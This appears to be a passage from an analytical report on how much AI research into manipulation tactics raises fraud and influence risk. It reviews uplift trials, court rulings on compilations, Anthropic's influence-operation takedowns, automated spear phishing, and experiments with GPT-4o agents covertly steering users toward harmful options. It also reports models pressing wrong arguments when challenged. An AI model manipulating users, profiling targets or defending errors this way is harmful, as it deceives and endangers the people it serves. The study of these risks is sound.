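| | 1,000 people reached | 1,000,000 people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Without research (2.0%) | 20 successes | 20,000 successes |
| With research (2.1%) | 21 successes | 21,000 successes |

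With both changes, successes rise from 20 to 21,000, a gain of 20,980. If N is the number of people reached, p is the chance of success, and ΔN and Δp are the increases in each, the gain has three parts:

gain = N × Δp + p × ΔN + ΔN × Δp

Research alone adds 1 victim (1,000 × 0.001), and automation alone adds 19,980 (999,000 × 0.02). The remaining 999 are added only when the fraudster has both, because he then uses the better tactics on the additional people.

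Those 999 victims make it hard to give a single figure for what research adds. If the fraudster writes by hand, research raises the number of victims from 20 to 21. If he has already automated his letters, the same research raises it from 20,000 to 21,000. Both are 5% increases, so U is 1.05 in each case, and a developer who looked only at this ratio would miss that research adds 1 victim in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

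Scale multiplies the effect research has on each attempt, which may be zero or negative. If the report leaves the fraudster's chance of success at 2.0%, research adds no victims, whether he targets 1,000 people or 1,000,000. If the report misleads him and lowers his chance to 1.9%, he gets 1,000 fewer victims among 1,000,000 people. Scale therefore supports the claim that research is dangerous only if there is also some evidence that research makes each attempt more likely to work.

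Better tactics are also limited because they can't raise a fraudster's success rate above 100%, while wider reach has no such limit. If his rate starts at 2%, research can multiply his successes by at most 50. The automation in the example multiplies them by 1,000.

The model is crude. It holds the chance of success constant as the campaign grows, although platforms may block the messages and people may ignore them. It counts a victim who loses £50 the same as one who loses a house. It also covers only research into tactics. Research into targets could change either number, by finding more people to contact or by picking out those most likely to believe the story.

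### A measured baseline from biology

Using the model requires measuring how much research adds to the chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured this for laboratory work, but no trial has yet done so for manipulation. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It remained unclear whether such an AI model would let novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

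Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives and safety training but no protocols.

The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. The 77 people in the other group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Premise 2 requires this kind of comparison because the internet group's results show what people actually achieved with public information,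 rather than what that information would allow in theory.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The language model group therefore did slightly worse, with a U of about 0.8. But because only nine people succeeded, this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have been anything from a large handicap to a considerable help.

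The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, but the work was much harder for novices than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to the AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small or moderate uplift is quite possible, but uplift well above 2.6 times looks unlikely for those people with those models.

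Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. As the weeks passed, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Like the internet group, someone who estimates an agent's uplift by imagining having one is judging it without having used it.

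Developers have since released more capable models. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in about the last two weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. They also studied novices, so their results don't measure what a trained team would gain.

The measured gain depends as much on the task as on the person. In the same month, Zhang (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone on biology problems that people solve on a computer. Novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems that allowed the comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial with 527 red teams, which play the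 part of attackers. Uplift was below the paper's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons overall, but slightly above it for radiological weapons.

Manipulation resembles the tasks in both biology studies. Writing a plan to defraud pensioners is desk work, like the problems in Zhang's study. Getting a particular pensioner to transfer her savings is more like growing cells, since she may not behave as the plan predicts. Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' full benefit. If the same is true of manipulation, an operator who lets an agent write the letters gains more than one who takes its advice and writes them himself.

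Greater skill doesn't lead to an equal increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the wet lab trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, but it makes sense because someone with the skill still needs a motive, materials and luck.

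### What a trial of manipulation would compare

An equivalent trial would need people to do the persuading and other people to be persuaded. It would also need to vary research and application separately, which Hong and colleagues had no reason to do. The simplest design has four groups:

| | A person writes the messages | An AI writes the messages |
|---|---|---|
| No AI research | The person has a search engine and the public record | The AI has only the goal |
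| AI research | The person also has the agent's report | The AI has the goal and the report |

Comparing the two groups on the left would give the research uplift for a human reader, and comparing the two in the top row would give the application uplift. The fourth group would show whether an AI that is already writing the messages becomes more effective when it is told the tactics. Researchers would need to record both how many people each group reached and what share of them acted, because a single total wouldn't separate reach from response rate. They could add a group with an ordinary chatbot and a group of experienced salespeople to see how the uplift changes with the baseline.

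Akbulut and colleagues have already built much of the target's side of such a trial. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and asked each to make a decision about a public policy, two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal to promote one option. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques.

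Afterwards, participants could commit part of a small bonus to their choice, such as a donation of up to £3, and the researchers then explained the deception. This is a sensible way to measure behaviour while keeping participants' losses small. But the control group shows only the effect of static text, not what a person who has read the public record could achieve by writing to someone. The design therefore can't separate research uplift from application uplift for a human manipulator. The results also differed by country. Twenty-two of the 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States were statistically significant, so a success rate from one country may be wrong for another.

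The size of the trial would determine how small an effect it could detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 2% to 4%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent conversations in each group, which is feasible. To detect the increase from 2.0% to 2.1% in the worked example, they would need about 315,000 in each. A trial of ordinary size could therefore show that the report doesn't double a novice's success rate, but it could not distinguish a gain of a tenth of a percentage point from no gain at all. In a campaign that reaches a million people, a gain of that size would mean 1,000 more victims.

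## Whether collecting and organising public material adds something new

Premise 3, that research returns only what the documents contain, can be false of a report as a whole even when it is true of every fact in it. For example, newspapers print death notices, public registers record house sales, and directories list telephone numbers. None of these sources contains a list of recently widowed people who have just sold a house, with their telephone numbers, but anyone who compares the three can make one.

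A report on manipulation tactics may or may not work the same way. Long before language models existed, American judges argued about compilations, usually because a government wanted to withhold one. Their decisions help show when a collection is more dangerous than its parts.

### Compilations in American courts

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS reporter and a press group had asked the FBI for its file on Charles Medico, whose family company was dominated by organised crime figures, according to a state crime commission. The FBI compiled these files, or "rap sheets", on more than 24 million people from records that police forces around the country sent in. The requesters wanted only the parts that were already public record, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect in that information.

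The Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between the records a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might find and a computerised summary in one place. Scattered records have what the government called "practical obscurity", meaning that anyone may read them but finding them takes so much work that hardly anyone does. The Court also pointed out that the government had spent public money collecting and indexing the records, and that nobody would need to request the summary if its contents were freely available.

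The last point applies to the thirty-page report too. Somebody who asks an agent to compile it presumably expects to save some effort, but that doesn't show how much. A patient reader could put together most of the report in a few days, whereas visiting every courthouse in the United States would take years. DISARM's volunteers have already put the tactics in a single list, so compiling them again would remove little practical obscurity.

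The Court was interpreting a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which the public can request federal documents, and its reasons concern people's control over information about themselves. The decision bears directly on target research because a rap sheet is a collection of facts about one man. The privacy reasoning doesn't apply to an army manual, which isn't about a particular person.

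Restricting compilations also has a drawback. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, complains of its far-reaching effects. Reporters may have to show that a document would reveal something about the government's conduct, which is hard to do before they have seen it. The teacher would have a similar complaint if developers restricted summaries of tactics.

A related idea among national-security lawyers, the mosaic theory, holds that pieces of information with little or no use on their own can become significant in combination. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the US government has increasingly relied on the theory to refuse requests for documents since the September 2001 attacks. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the idea is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

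David Pozen, then a law student, criticised this use of the theory in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. According to WNYC Studios, which interviewed him, he argued that it is inherently especially prone to abuse. Almost any document might matter to somebody who holds the right other pieces, so an official can always claim that releasing it is dangerous, and a judge who doesn't know the other pieces can hardly contradict the claim. Claims about AI agents need the same caution. Anyone who calls a compilation of tactics dangerous should be able to name the pieces and explain what they make together, which takes one sentence for the death notices and house sales but is much harder for an army manual and a report on pre-ticked boxes.

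The mosaic theory is more convincing when the pieces are facts about one person. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court heard the case of a suspect whose car the police had tracked by GPS for about a month. emptywheel's blog post *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes the passage where the judges borrowed the theory from national-security cases. Any passer-by could have seen the car on a given afternoon, but nobody would have seen every trip, and only the full month revealed the driver's habits.

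The nearest precedent for a dispute about published documents is a case about the hydrogen bomb. In February 1979 *The Progressive* magazine sent the Department of Energy an article on the bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. The government sued the magazine, which argued that everything in the article was available to any diligent reader. The government replied that much of it wasn't public, and that it could censor even public information if bringing it together threatened immediate and irreparable harm to the country. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred the magazine from printing the disputed technical passages.

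Judge Warren gave weight to the skill needed to compile public information. Morland had to recognise which facts mattered, and to ask the right questions or guess well. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb can't be built in a basement, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an elementary point in their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

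This reasoning would strongly support the reply if the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin had relied on compilation alone, but Judge Warren also found that the article contained concepts that nobody had published. In June the magazine asked him to reconsider. It cited several newspaper and magazine articles, and two government reports that officials had declassified by mistake and left on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren kept the order in place because he found that only Morland's article set out all three of the bomb's key concepts accurately and in detail. He saw a marked difference between specifying the three concepts that mattered and mentioning many that might not matter.

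The order didn't last, and the government itself moved to dismiss it, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time. By then a Wisconsin newspaper had printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer. The government suspected that scientists had leaked secrets, but whether or not they had, stopping one compilation achieved little once someone else had published another.

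### No single secret to assemble

Manipulation tactics such as flattery, false urgency and invented authority can each work alone, and someone who combines them badly can still take a pensioner's savings. A hydrogen bomb, by contrast, works only if its designers combine a few specific ideas correctly. An expert opinion in *The United States vs. The Progressive* located the bomb's basic secret in eleven lines of Morland's manuscript, but no passage that short would turn an honest person into a successful fraudster.

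Failed attempts also set a fraudster back less than they set back a weapons programme. If a pensioner hangs up, the fraudster has lost two minutes and can ring the next number. But he can't easily learn which of two scripts works better, since that can take a thousand conversations with each. An accurate ranking of tactics would spare him that testing. An agent could in principle derive one by pooling many small studies, none of which contains the ranking.

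This is the most serious exception to premise 3 for research into tactics, but it depends on the right studies having been published, and the published evidence is patchy and often exaggerated. An agent working from it would find it easier to rank tactics confidently than correctly. Even a correct ranking of ways to sell identity theft protection might not hold for telephone fraud.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, supplies some useful terms here. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the types he distinguishes are:

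- Data hazards, which come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- Idea hazards, which come from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. A suitably prepared person can work out the details.
- Attention hazards, which come from pointing out that some idea or piece of data is especially potent, even if it is already public.

Bostrom thinks that discussing an idea can do further harm even when the idea is already public. There are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary must first find a promising one, so drawing attention to it can help them. He calls this an attention hazard. If he is right, the fact that material has been published doesn't show that repeating it is harmless.

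Idea hazards matter little for manipulation, because children discover most of the ideas for themselves. Data hazards matter a great deal, but the dangerous data are about people. A fraudster can immediately use a name, a telephone number and the date of a funeral, whereas a tactic such as flattery involves no technical data comparable to a pathogen's genetic sequence.

Attention hazards apply to manipulation tactics. A chapter on what works best against the recently bereaved might point a reader to something he had overlooked. How much this adds depends on how hard it would otherwise have been to find. Fraudsters already know that lonely people make good targets, and they can copy one another, so their search is shorter than that of someone choosing among unfamiliar weapons. The chapter would probably help a novice more than an experienced fraudster.

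Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, if a model discusses every tactic but one, its user knows which one to look up. However, Bostrom only catalogues possible harms and does not estimate how common or serious they are.

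### Summaries, plans and target research

"Research" can produce a summary of tactics, a working plan or facts about targets, and the public record covers them to very different degrees.

A summary of tactics, like the thirty pages in the example, describes methods and past cases. The public record covers this kind of material best, because volunteers, civil servants and regulators have already written such summaries. An agent can write a shorter or clearer one and choose material to suit the reader's purpose.

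A working plan applies the methods to one purpose. It specifies who will pose as whom, which group to approach first, what to send on which day, and what to do when a bank or a journalist starts asking questions. Published doctrine provides headings, such as the seven phases in the American manual, but someone still has to write the plan for a particular case, such as defrauding pensioners in Leeds this winter. Past plans can still serve as models. Bostrom calls this a template hazard and gives the example of a firm's processes or organisational structure, which a competitor might imitate.

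The public record covers research on individual targets least. Many facts about particular people are public, but they are scattered, as the Supreme Court described, and they go out of date. A list of widows from last spring leaves out women whose husbands died in the summer. An agent that can search, match and update records removes the effort that used to protect these people, even if it opens only documents its user could already have read.

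A defender of the argument can accept all of this, because the conclusion is only about researching tactics and a list of widows isn't a tactic. But a developer who relied on the argument would have to notice when a user switched from asking how a trick works to asking whom it would work on, which can happen in one sentence halfway through an innocent conversation.

### Manuals without an office

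Anthropic's September report includes cases of both planning and target research. Anthropic removed three accounts whose users worked in or for Iranian state propaganda institutions. The institutions were an organisation under the culture ministry, a propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory.

The users had Claude write doctrine manuals, campaign plans, systems of invented personas and databases of targets. The manuals included early-warning procedures and schemes for when to amplify posts. Other documents laid out a nine-part portfolio for influence abroad and the organisation of the supreme leader's funeral. The operations ran in six languages, with plans to expand to 20. Anthropic judges that documents of this complexity would otherwise have required a fully staffed programme office.

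This partly supports the reply, because the manuals were specific to these institutions, so nobody could have downloaded them, and Claude helped to organise the operations as well as write their content. But Anthropic's judgement is about labour, which these institutions already had. The Mashhad group ran a content factory with dozens of activists and took its purpose from state doctrine. The institutions' planners might have written similar manuals without AI, only more slowly. Two amateurs with no office would gain more, provided the plan was any good. A long manual with official branding may also improve its author's standing in a ministry more than it helps the campaign.

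Anthropic saw channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards distributing some of the content, but that doesn't show whether the manuals helped or whether anyone believed what they read. Outside measurements don't show this either. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* estimated that 293,666 users viewed divisive posts from the feeds of suspected Iran-aligned accounts on Bluesky in March 2026, but CSIS did not firmly attribute those accounts to Iran, and nothing links them to the accounts Anthropic removed.

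Anthropic found that operators in several of the influence campaigns it investigated kept their doctrine in text files and reused it almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. It also found lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for evading detection. Because the set-up was shared, people could produce matching content without coordinating or even knowing about one another. One operator was building a course to teach the workflow.

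Offices have long reused manuals, but staff have to read, remember and follow them. A language model can receive a whole manual at the start of every session. If someone spends 40 hours preparing a doctrine file and uses it in 400 sessions, the preparation comes to six minutes a session.

That calculation doesn't clearly favour either side. Research is more worthwhile when its results are easy to reuse, which is consistent with the reply. But easy reuse also makes an agent's help with the research less important, because an operator who will use the file 400 times can justify spending a week writing it himself. He could even skip the research and load a published document. In an operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, one user loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the model's memory as "strategic base data" for the others. Reuse shows that operators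 found the files convenient, but not that the files made their messages more persuasive.

### Profiling voters and recruits

The Malaysian case involved research on targets. Anthropic removed an account running a commercial platform for manipulating elections, and traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operators supplied census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, and used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. The system focused on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. The platform also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X.

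Census tables are public in most countries, though voter records often come with restrictions. Either way, no published document contained the finished profiles, so premise 3 fails here as it does for the list of widows. The baseline is still fairly high, because political parties have worked with voter files for decades and a well-funded campaign could have hired analysts to do something similar. A constituency profile also describes averages. If 60% of the voters in a seat share a religion, a message that appeals to it also goes to the other 40%.

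The platform's dashboards showed engagement in the millions for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures, which came from the operators' own tools, and found no evidence that the content had spread into authentic communities. The operators also had a commercial reason to make the numbers look impressive, because they sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

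In another of Anthropic's cases, the work came closer to choosing individual victims. The user wanted to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that he was a contractor for Chinese state security. He extracted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and Claude turned them into structured records in Chinese. These included profiles of people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Messages in a WhatsApp group aren't part of the public record, but the members had already shared each detail with the rest of their group. Reading months of messages in a language he didn't know would once have taken the recruiter a long time.

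These findings all come from Anthropic, which can't observe an influence operation once the content leaves its platform. Most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to appear vigilant and, perhaps, to describe its product as highly capable. The cases are good evidence that people use models for planning and target research, but not of how much harm followed or how well the same people would have done without AI.

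### Phishing

Phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give up a password, allows a more direct measurement. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched for information about each target, wrote a profile and composed a personalised email from it. They tested four kinds of email on a total of 101 participants:

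| Type of email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with a person's help | 56% |

The tool's information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and its profiles were wrong for only 4% of participants.

The automated emails had an uplift ratio of 4.5 compared with the generic emails and 1 compared with the experts' emails. The tool therefore did no better than a skilled person, but it didn't need one, which matters to anyone with more targets than they have time for. The experiment can't show how much of the difference between the 12% and 54% click rates came from knowing about the target, because the personalised emails may also have been better written. The groups averaged only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere between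 about a third and three quarters. Clicking a link also doesn't necessarily lead to losing money.

The experiment is now two years old, and later models are much better at long searches. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group has since used AI to gather information from public sources and build target lists for phishing. The targets were mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and included officials, diplomats and drone manufacturers. AI-driven workflows also sent the emails and monitored whether they had worked, and the human operator mainly refined the instructions. Anthropic gives no click rates, so the case can't be used to update the experiment's 54% click rate. It does show a capable group automating the collection of facts about its targets that no published guide to phishing could have provided.

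## Whether being told the tactics makes an AI more effective

Looking up a widow's address and the date she sold her house can help a language model because those facts are new to it, but flattery is not new to it. Premise 2 claims that the model has probably learned the tactics already. Researchers can test this by giving two copies of a model the same hidden goal, telling only one of them the tactics, and comparing what happens to the people who talk to each copy.

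### An agent with a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did almost exactly this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They recruited 233 adults through the Chinese app WeChat and Prolific, a British site for paid research participants, and asked each person to make three imaginary decisions. Half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a website for buying clothes. The other half decided how to cope with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

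Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping decisions, one harmful option was a suspiciously cheap product that didn't exist. Another had more features than the shopper wanted and went over budget. The third had a low initial price but came with a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants rated all four options out of ten, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

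The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and differed in their instructions:

- The neutral agent had to give unbiased help in the user's interest.
- The manipulative agent had to steer the user covertly towards one particular harmful option. Its prompt offered 100 points for that option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one.
- The third agent had the same goal and the same points, plus a list of eleven manipulation tactics, each with a description and an example.

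Sabour and colleagues compiled the list from six publications, including a 1987 psychology article, *Tactics of Manipulation*, and a paper on manipulative marketing. The list is a small digest of the public record, much like one an agent might compile for its user. The tactics include flattery, guilt, false urgency, invented evidence and changing the subject when a drawback comes up. The list's example of urgency is telling the user that the deal ends today.

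In the four-group design, this experiment comes close to comparing an AI that has only the goal with one that also has the report. The main measure was how often people made a harmful shift, meaning their top-rated option changed from the good one to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shopping decisions** | | | |
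| Harmful shifts | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Change in rating of the good option | +1.00 | −0.60 | −1.34 |
| Change in rating of the option the agent promoted | +0.21 | +1.50 | +1.66 |
| **Emotional decisions** | | | |
| Harmful shifts | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Change in rating of the good option | +1.03 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Change in rating of the option the agent promoted | −0.29 | +1.44 | +0.62 |

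(The neutral agent promoted nothing, so its column gives the change for the option that the other two agents promoted. The abstract of the paper's February 2025 version has 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two shopping figures, but the results and the detailed tables agree on the figures given here.)

Both agents with a hidden goal did far more damage than the neutral one. Giving an agent the list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful shifts. The agent with the list had an uplift ratio of 0.97 for shopping and 0.98 for emotional decisions, compared with the same agent without it. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for each person's repeated decisions, personality and background, and its estimates for the two manipulative agents were nearly identical.

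The ratings were mixed. In the shopping decisions, people's opinion of the good option fell about twice as far when the agent had the list. In the emotional decisions, the agent without the list did more to promote its chosen option. Sabour and colleagues mention the shopping result as a sign that tactics may amplify manipulation where people defer to an AI's apparent expertise. This is possible, but in neither kind of decision did the two agents' final ratings differ significantly once they corrected for the number of comparisons. The list may plausibly help the agent in shopping decisions and hinder it in emotional ones, but it is also plausible that the list has no effect in either and the differences are noise.

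### What the agent without the list already had

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but their manipulative agent also had instructions to work out the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, consider the weaknesses that go with the user's personality, and then select a strategy before replying. The experiment therefore measures what a list of tactics adds to an agent that already has orders to manipulate and a procedure for doing it. It doesn't show how an agent with a goal and no such orders would behave, such as the software agent whose goal is to keep its access.

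All three agents also received each participant's results from a short personality test. Because the agents all had the same kind of information about their targets, the result has no bearing on whether researching a target helps.

In the shopping decisions, the neutral agent moved people to the good option in 31.7% of its conversations, against about 5% for the two manipulators. Part of the gap between the neutral agent and the manipulators therefore comes from the loss of good advice. The experiment had no group that decided without talking to an AI, so it can't separate the harm of being manipulated from the harm of not being helped.

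Participants also lost nothing by choosing badly. The products were imaginary, and bonuses went to people who had good conversations and finished on time, whatever they chose. The average age in each group was between 29 and 33, and the researchers excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness to avoid distressing them. The exclusion was right, but the people who remained are a poor stand-in for a lonely pensioner deciding whether to move her savings.

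### How much the experiment could have missed

The P value of 1.00 for the difference in harmful shifts between the two manipulative agents does not prove that they were equally effective. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two agents were really the same. Sabour and colleagues made three comparisons for each outcome, so they multiplied each P value by three to reduce the risk of false positives and capped the result at 1. Without the correction, the value for shopping would have been about 0.79, which is quite compatible with no effect but also with a modest effect in either direction.

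In the shopping group, 38 people made 114 decisions with each manipulative agent. The rate of harmful shifts was 1.8 percentage points lower with the list, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −14 to +11. For emotional decisions, it runs from about −14 to +12. Averaging the two domains narrows the interval to between −10 and +8. These intervals are slightly too narrow because the calculation counts one person's three decisions as if three people had made them.

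Large benefits from the list are therefore unlikely, at least with this model and these decisions, but small ones are still plausible. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the shopping group if the list raised harmful shifts by about 17 points, from 61% to 78%. A five-point effect would still matter in a large campaign, but the experiment had roughly a one-in-eight chance of detecting one. A reliable test would have needed about 1,450 decisions per group.

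The list also had limited room to help. In about 85% of shopping decisions with the agent that lacked it, people preferred a harmful option at the end of the conversation, counting those who had preferred one from the start, compared with about 52% with the neutral agent. Even a perfect set of tactics could have added only 15 points to the 85%. Tactics might matter more on a harder task, such as persuading a suspicious person to hand over real money, where an agent without them would usually fail.

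### Whether the tactics made people suspicious

The list may also have made the agent's influence easier to notice, which the averages would not show. Sabour and colleagues asked participants for their overall impressions, but not whether the agent seemed to have a motive of its own. Among the shoppers, 28.9% of those who talked to the agent with the list still mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the agent without it and none of those who talked to the neutral agent.

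This fits the idea that textbook tactics are easier to spot than an AI's ordinary way of steering a conversation. But the percentages represent 11 people and 5 people, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.27 after correction). In the emotional decisions, the figures were 9.8% and 8.1%. It would be a mistake to treat one non-significant result as evidence that the list changed nothing and another as evidence that it made people suspicious. Harmful shifts were also about as common with both agents, so suspicion didn't noticeably protect the shoppers as a group.

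Four of the listed tactics accounted for more than 80% of the agent's replies in both domains: charm, associating the option with pleasure, changing the subject and presenting drawbacks as benefits. The agent used invented evidence in 3.9% of its replies about shopping, false urgency in 3.0% and guilt in 2.4%. In the emotional conversations, guilt was about twice as common and false urgency was almost absent. The agent evidently fitted its tactics to the situation without being given a table of which tactic suits which problem.

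The four tactics the agent used most are common in everyday selling. An agent without the list might have used them just as often, which would explain why the outcomes were so similar, but Sabour and colleagues report how often each tactic was used only for the agent that had the list.

The researchers also had to decide whether to publish their tactics. Releasing the prompts would let others check the work, but it might also help someone build a manipulative agent. They released the prompts, partly because their results suggested that the main risk comes from the hidden objective and that sophisticated strategies add little. Their reasoning resembles the argument about the thirty-page report, on a smaller scale. It seems reasonable for a list of eleven familiar tactics, but it relies more on the absence of a difference than 114 decisions per group can justify.

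### Google DeepMind's two prompts

The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had over forty times as many participants, so sample size is less of a problem. One of its two prompts included instructions to use specific manipulative cues and the other gave only the hidden goal, so their results can be compared like those of Sabour's manipulative agents.

However, the researchers told only the model without the cues not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. If the model with the cues did better, the reason could be either the list of tactics or the lack of a ban on lying. If it did no better, a benefit from lying could have cancelled out a loss from clumsy tactics. A cleaner test would apply the same rule about deception to both models.

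Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used manipulative cues, which they call propensity, and how far participants changed their beliefs and behaviour, which they call efficacy. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. If it had, developers could have estimated harm before release by counting cues in a model's replies, without recruiting thousands of people.

This finding counts against the view that the tactics themselves produce the effect. If each additional appeal to guilt or fear influenced people a little more, conversations with more of these appeals should generally have had larger effects. Particular cues could still work on particular people. A model may also use more cues when a conversation is going badly, which would hide a real benefit.

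The outcome measure also doesn't show how a model changed someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues call it *persuasive* efficacy because a participant may have been persuaded by a good reason. A model that works on people's fears could move them as far as one that gives a one-sided but accurate account of an investment fund, but its process would be worse. An operator who tells a model to manipulate may therefore cause more process harm without making it more persuasive.

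### Facts instead of techniques

Research on political persuasion offers one reason why named tactics might add so little. In large experiments that Akbulut and colleagues summarise, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversational AI persuaded people mainly through replies rich in facts. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. Lin and colleagues (2025) also found, in experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, that AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

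If this holds more widely, a manipulator's agent would gain more from reading about the subject at hand than about tactics such as scarcity and social proof. An agent trying to persuade someone about fracking would do better to read about fracking, and one trying to persuade a pensioner to move her savings would do better to learn the rules of her pension scheme, the current interest rates and the name of the form she would have to sign. Many of these facts are public, and although they aren't tactics, they make a caller sound as though he works in pensions.

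The results of political experiments may not apply to fraud. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after hearing relevant evidence may have been persuaded rationally, and researchers who study this are largely measuring something other than manipulation. A voter also has little to lose by agreeing with a chatbot. A fraudster can deceive people by inventing facts or by selecting true ones to mislead. He would still need his victim to trust him, and flattery may well do more to build trust than to change political opinions.

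The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from what each team meant by personalisation. Knowing that a target was recently bereaved helps a fraudster decide what to say to her on the phone in a way that knowing her personality score does not. A weak effect from personality scores is therefore poor evidence that researching a target is useless.

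### Already known, or not needed

If the list really does add next to nothing, that may be because the model already knew the tactics or because tactics of this kind have little effect on whether people give in.

Models appear to use persuasive rhetoric without being asked. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants challenged a model's analysis, the model tended to argue harder instead of reconsidering, even when it was wrong. It combined claims to credibility with logical arguments and emotional appeals, a habit the article calls "persuasion bombing".

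Those three kinds of appeal come from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which has been public for some 2,300 years, so no model needs an agent to look them up. The consultants' experience is only partly relevant, because a logical argument isn't manipulation, and a model that defends a mistaken spreadsheet has no hidden plan for the person reading it. The finding is about what models write when challenged, so it supports the idea that they can already produce this rhetoric, but it gives no reason to think the rhetoric is effective.

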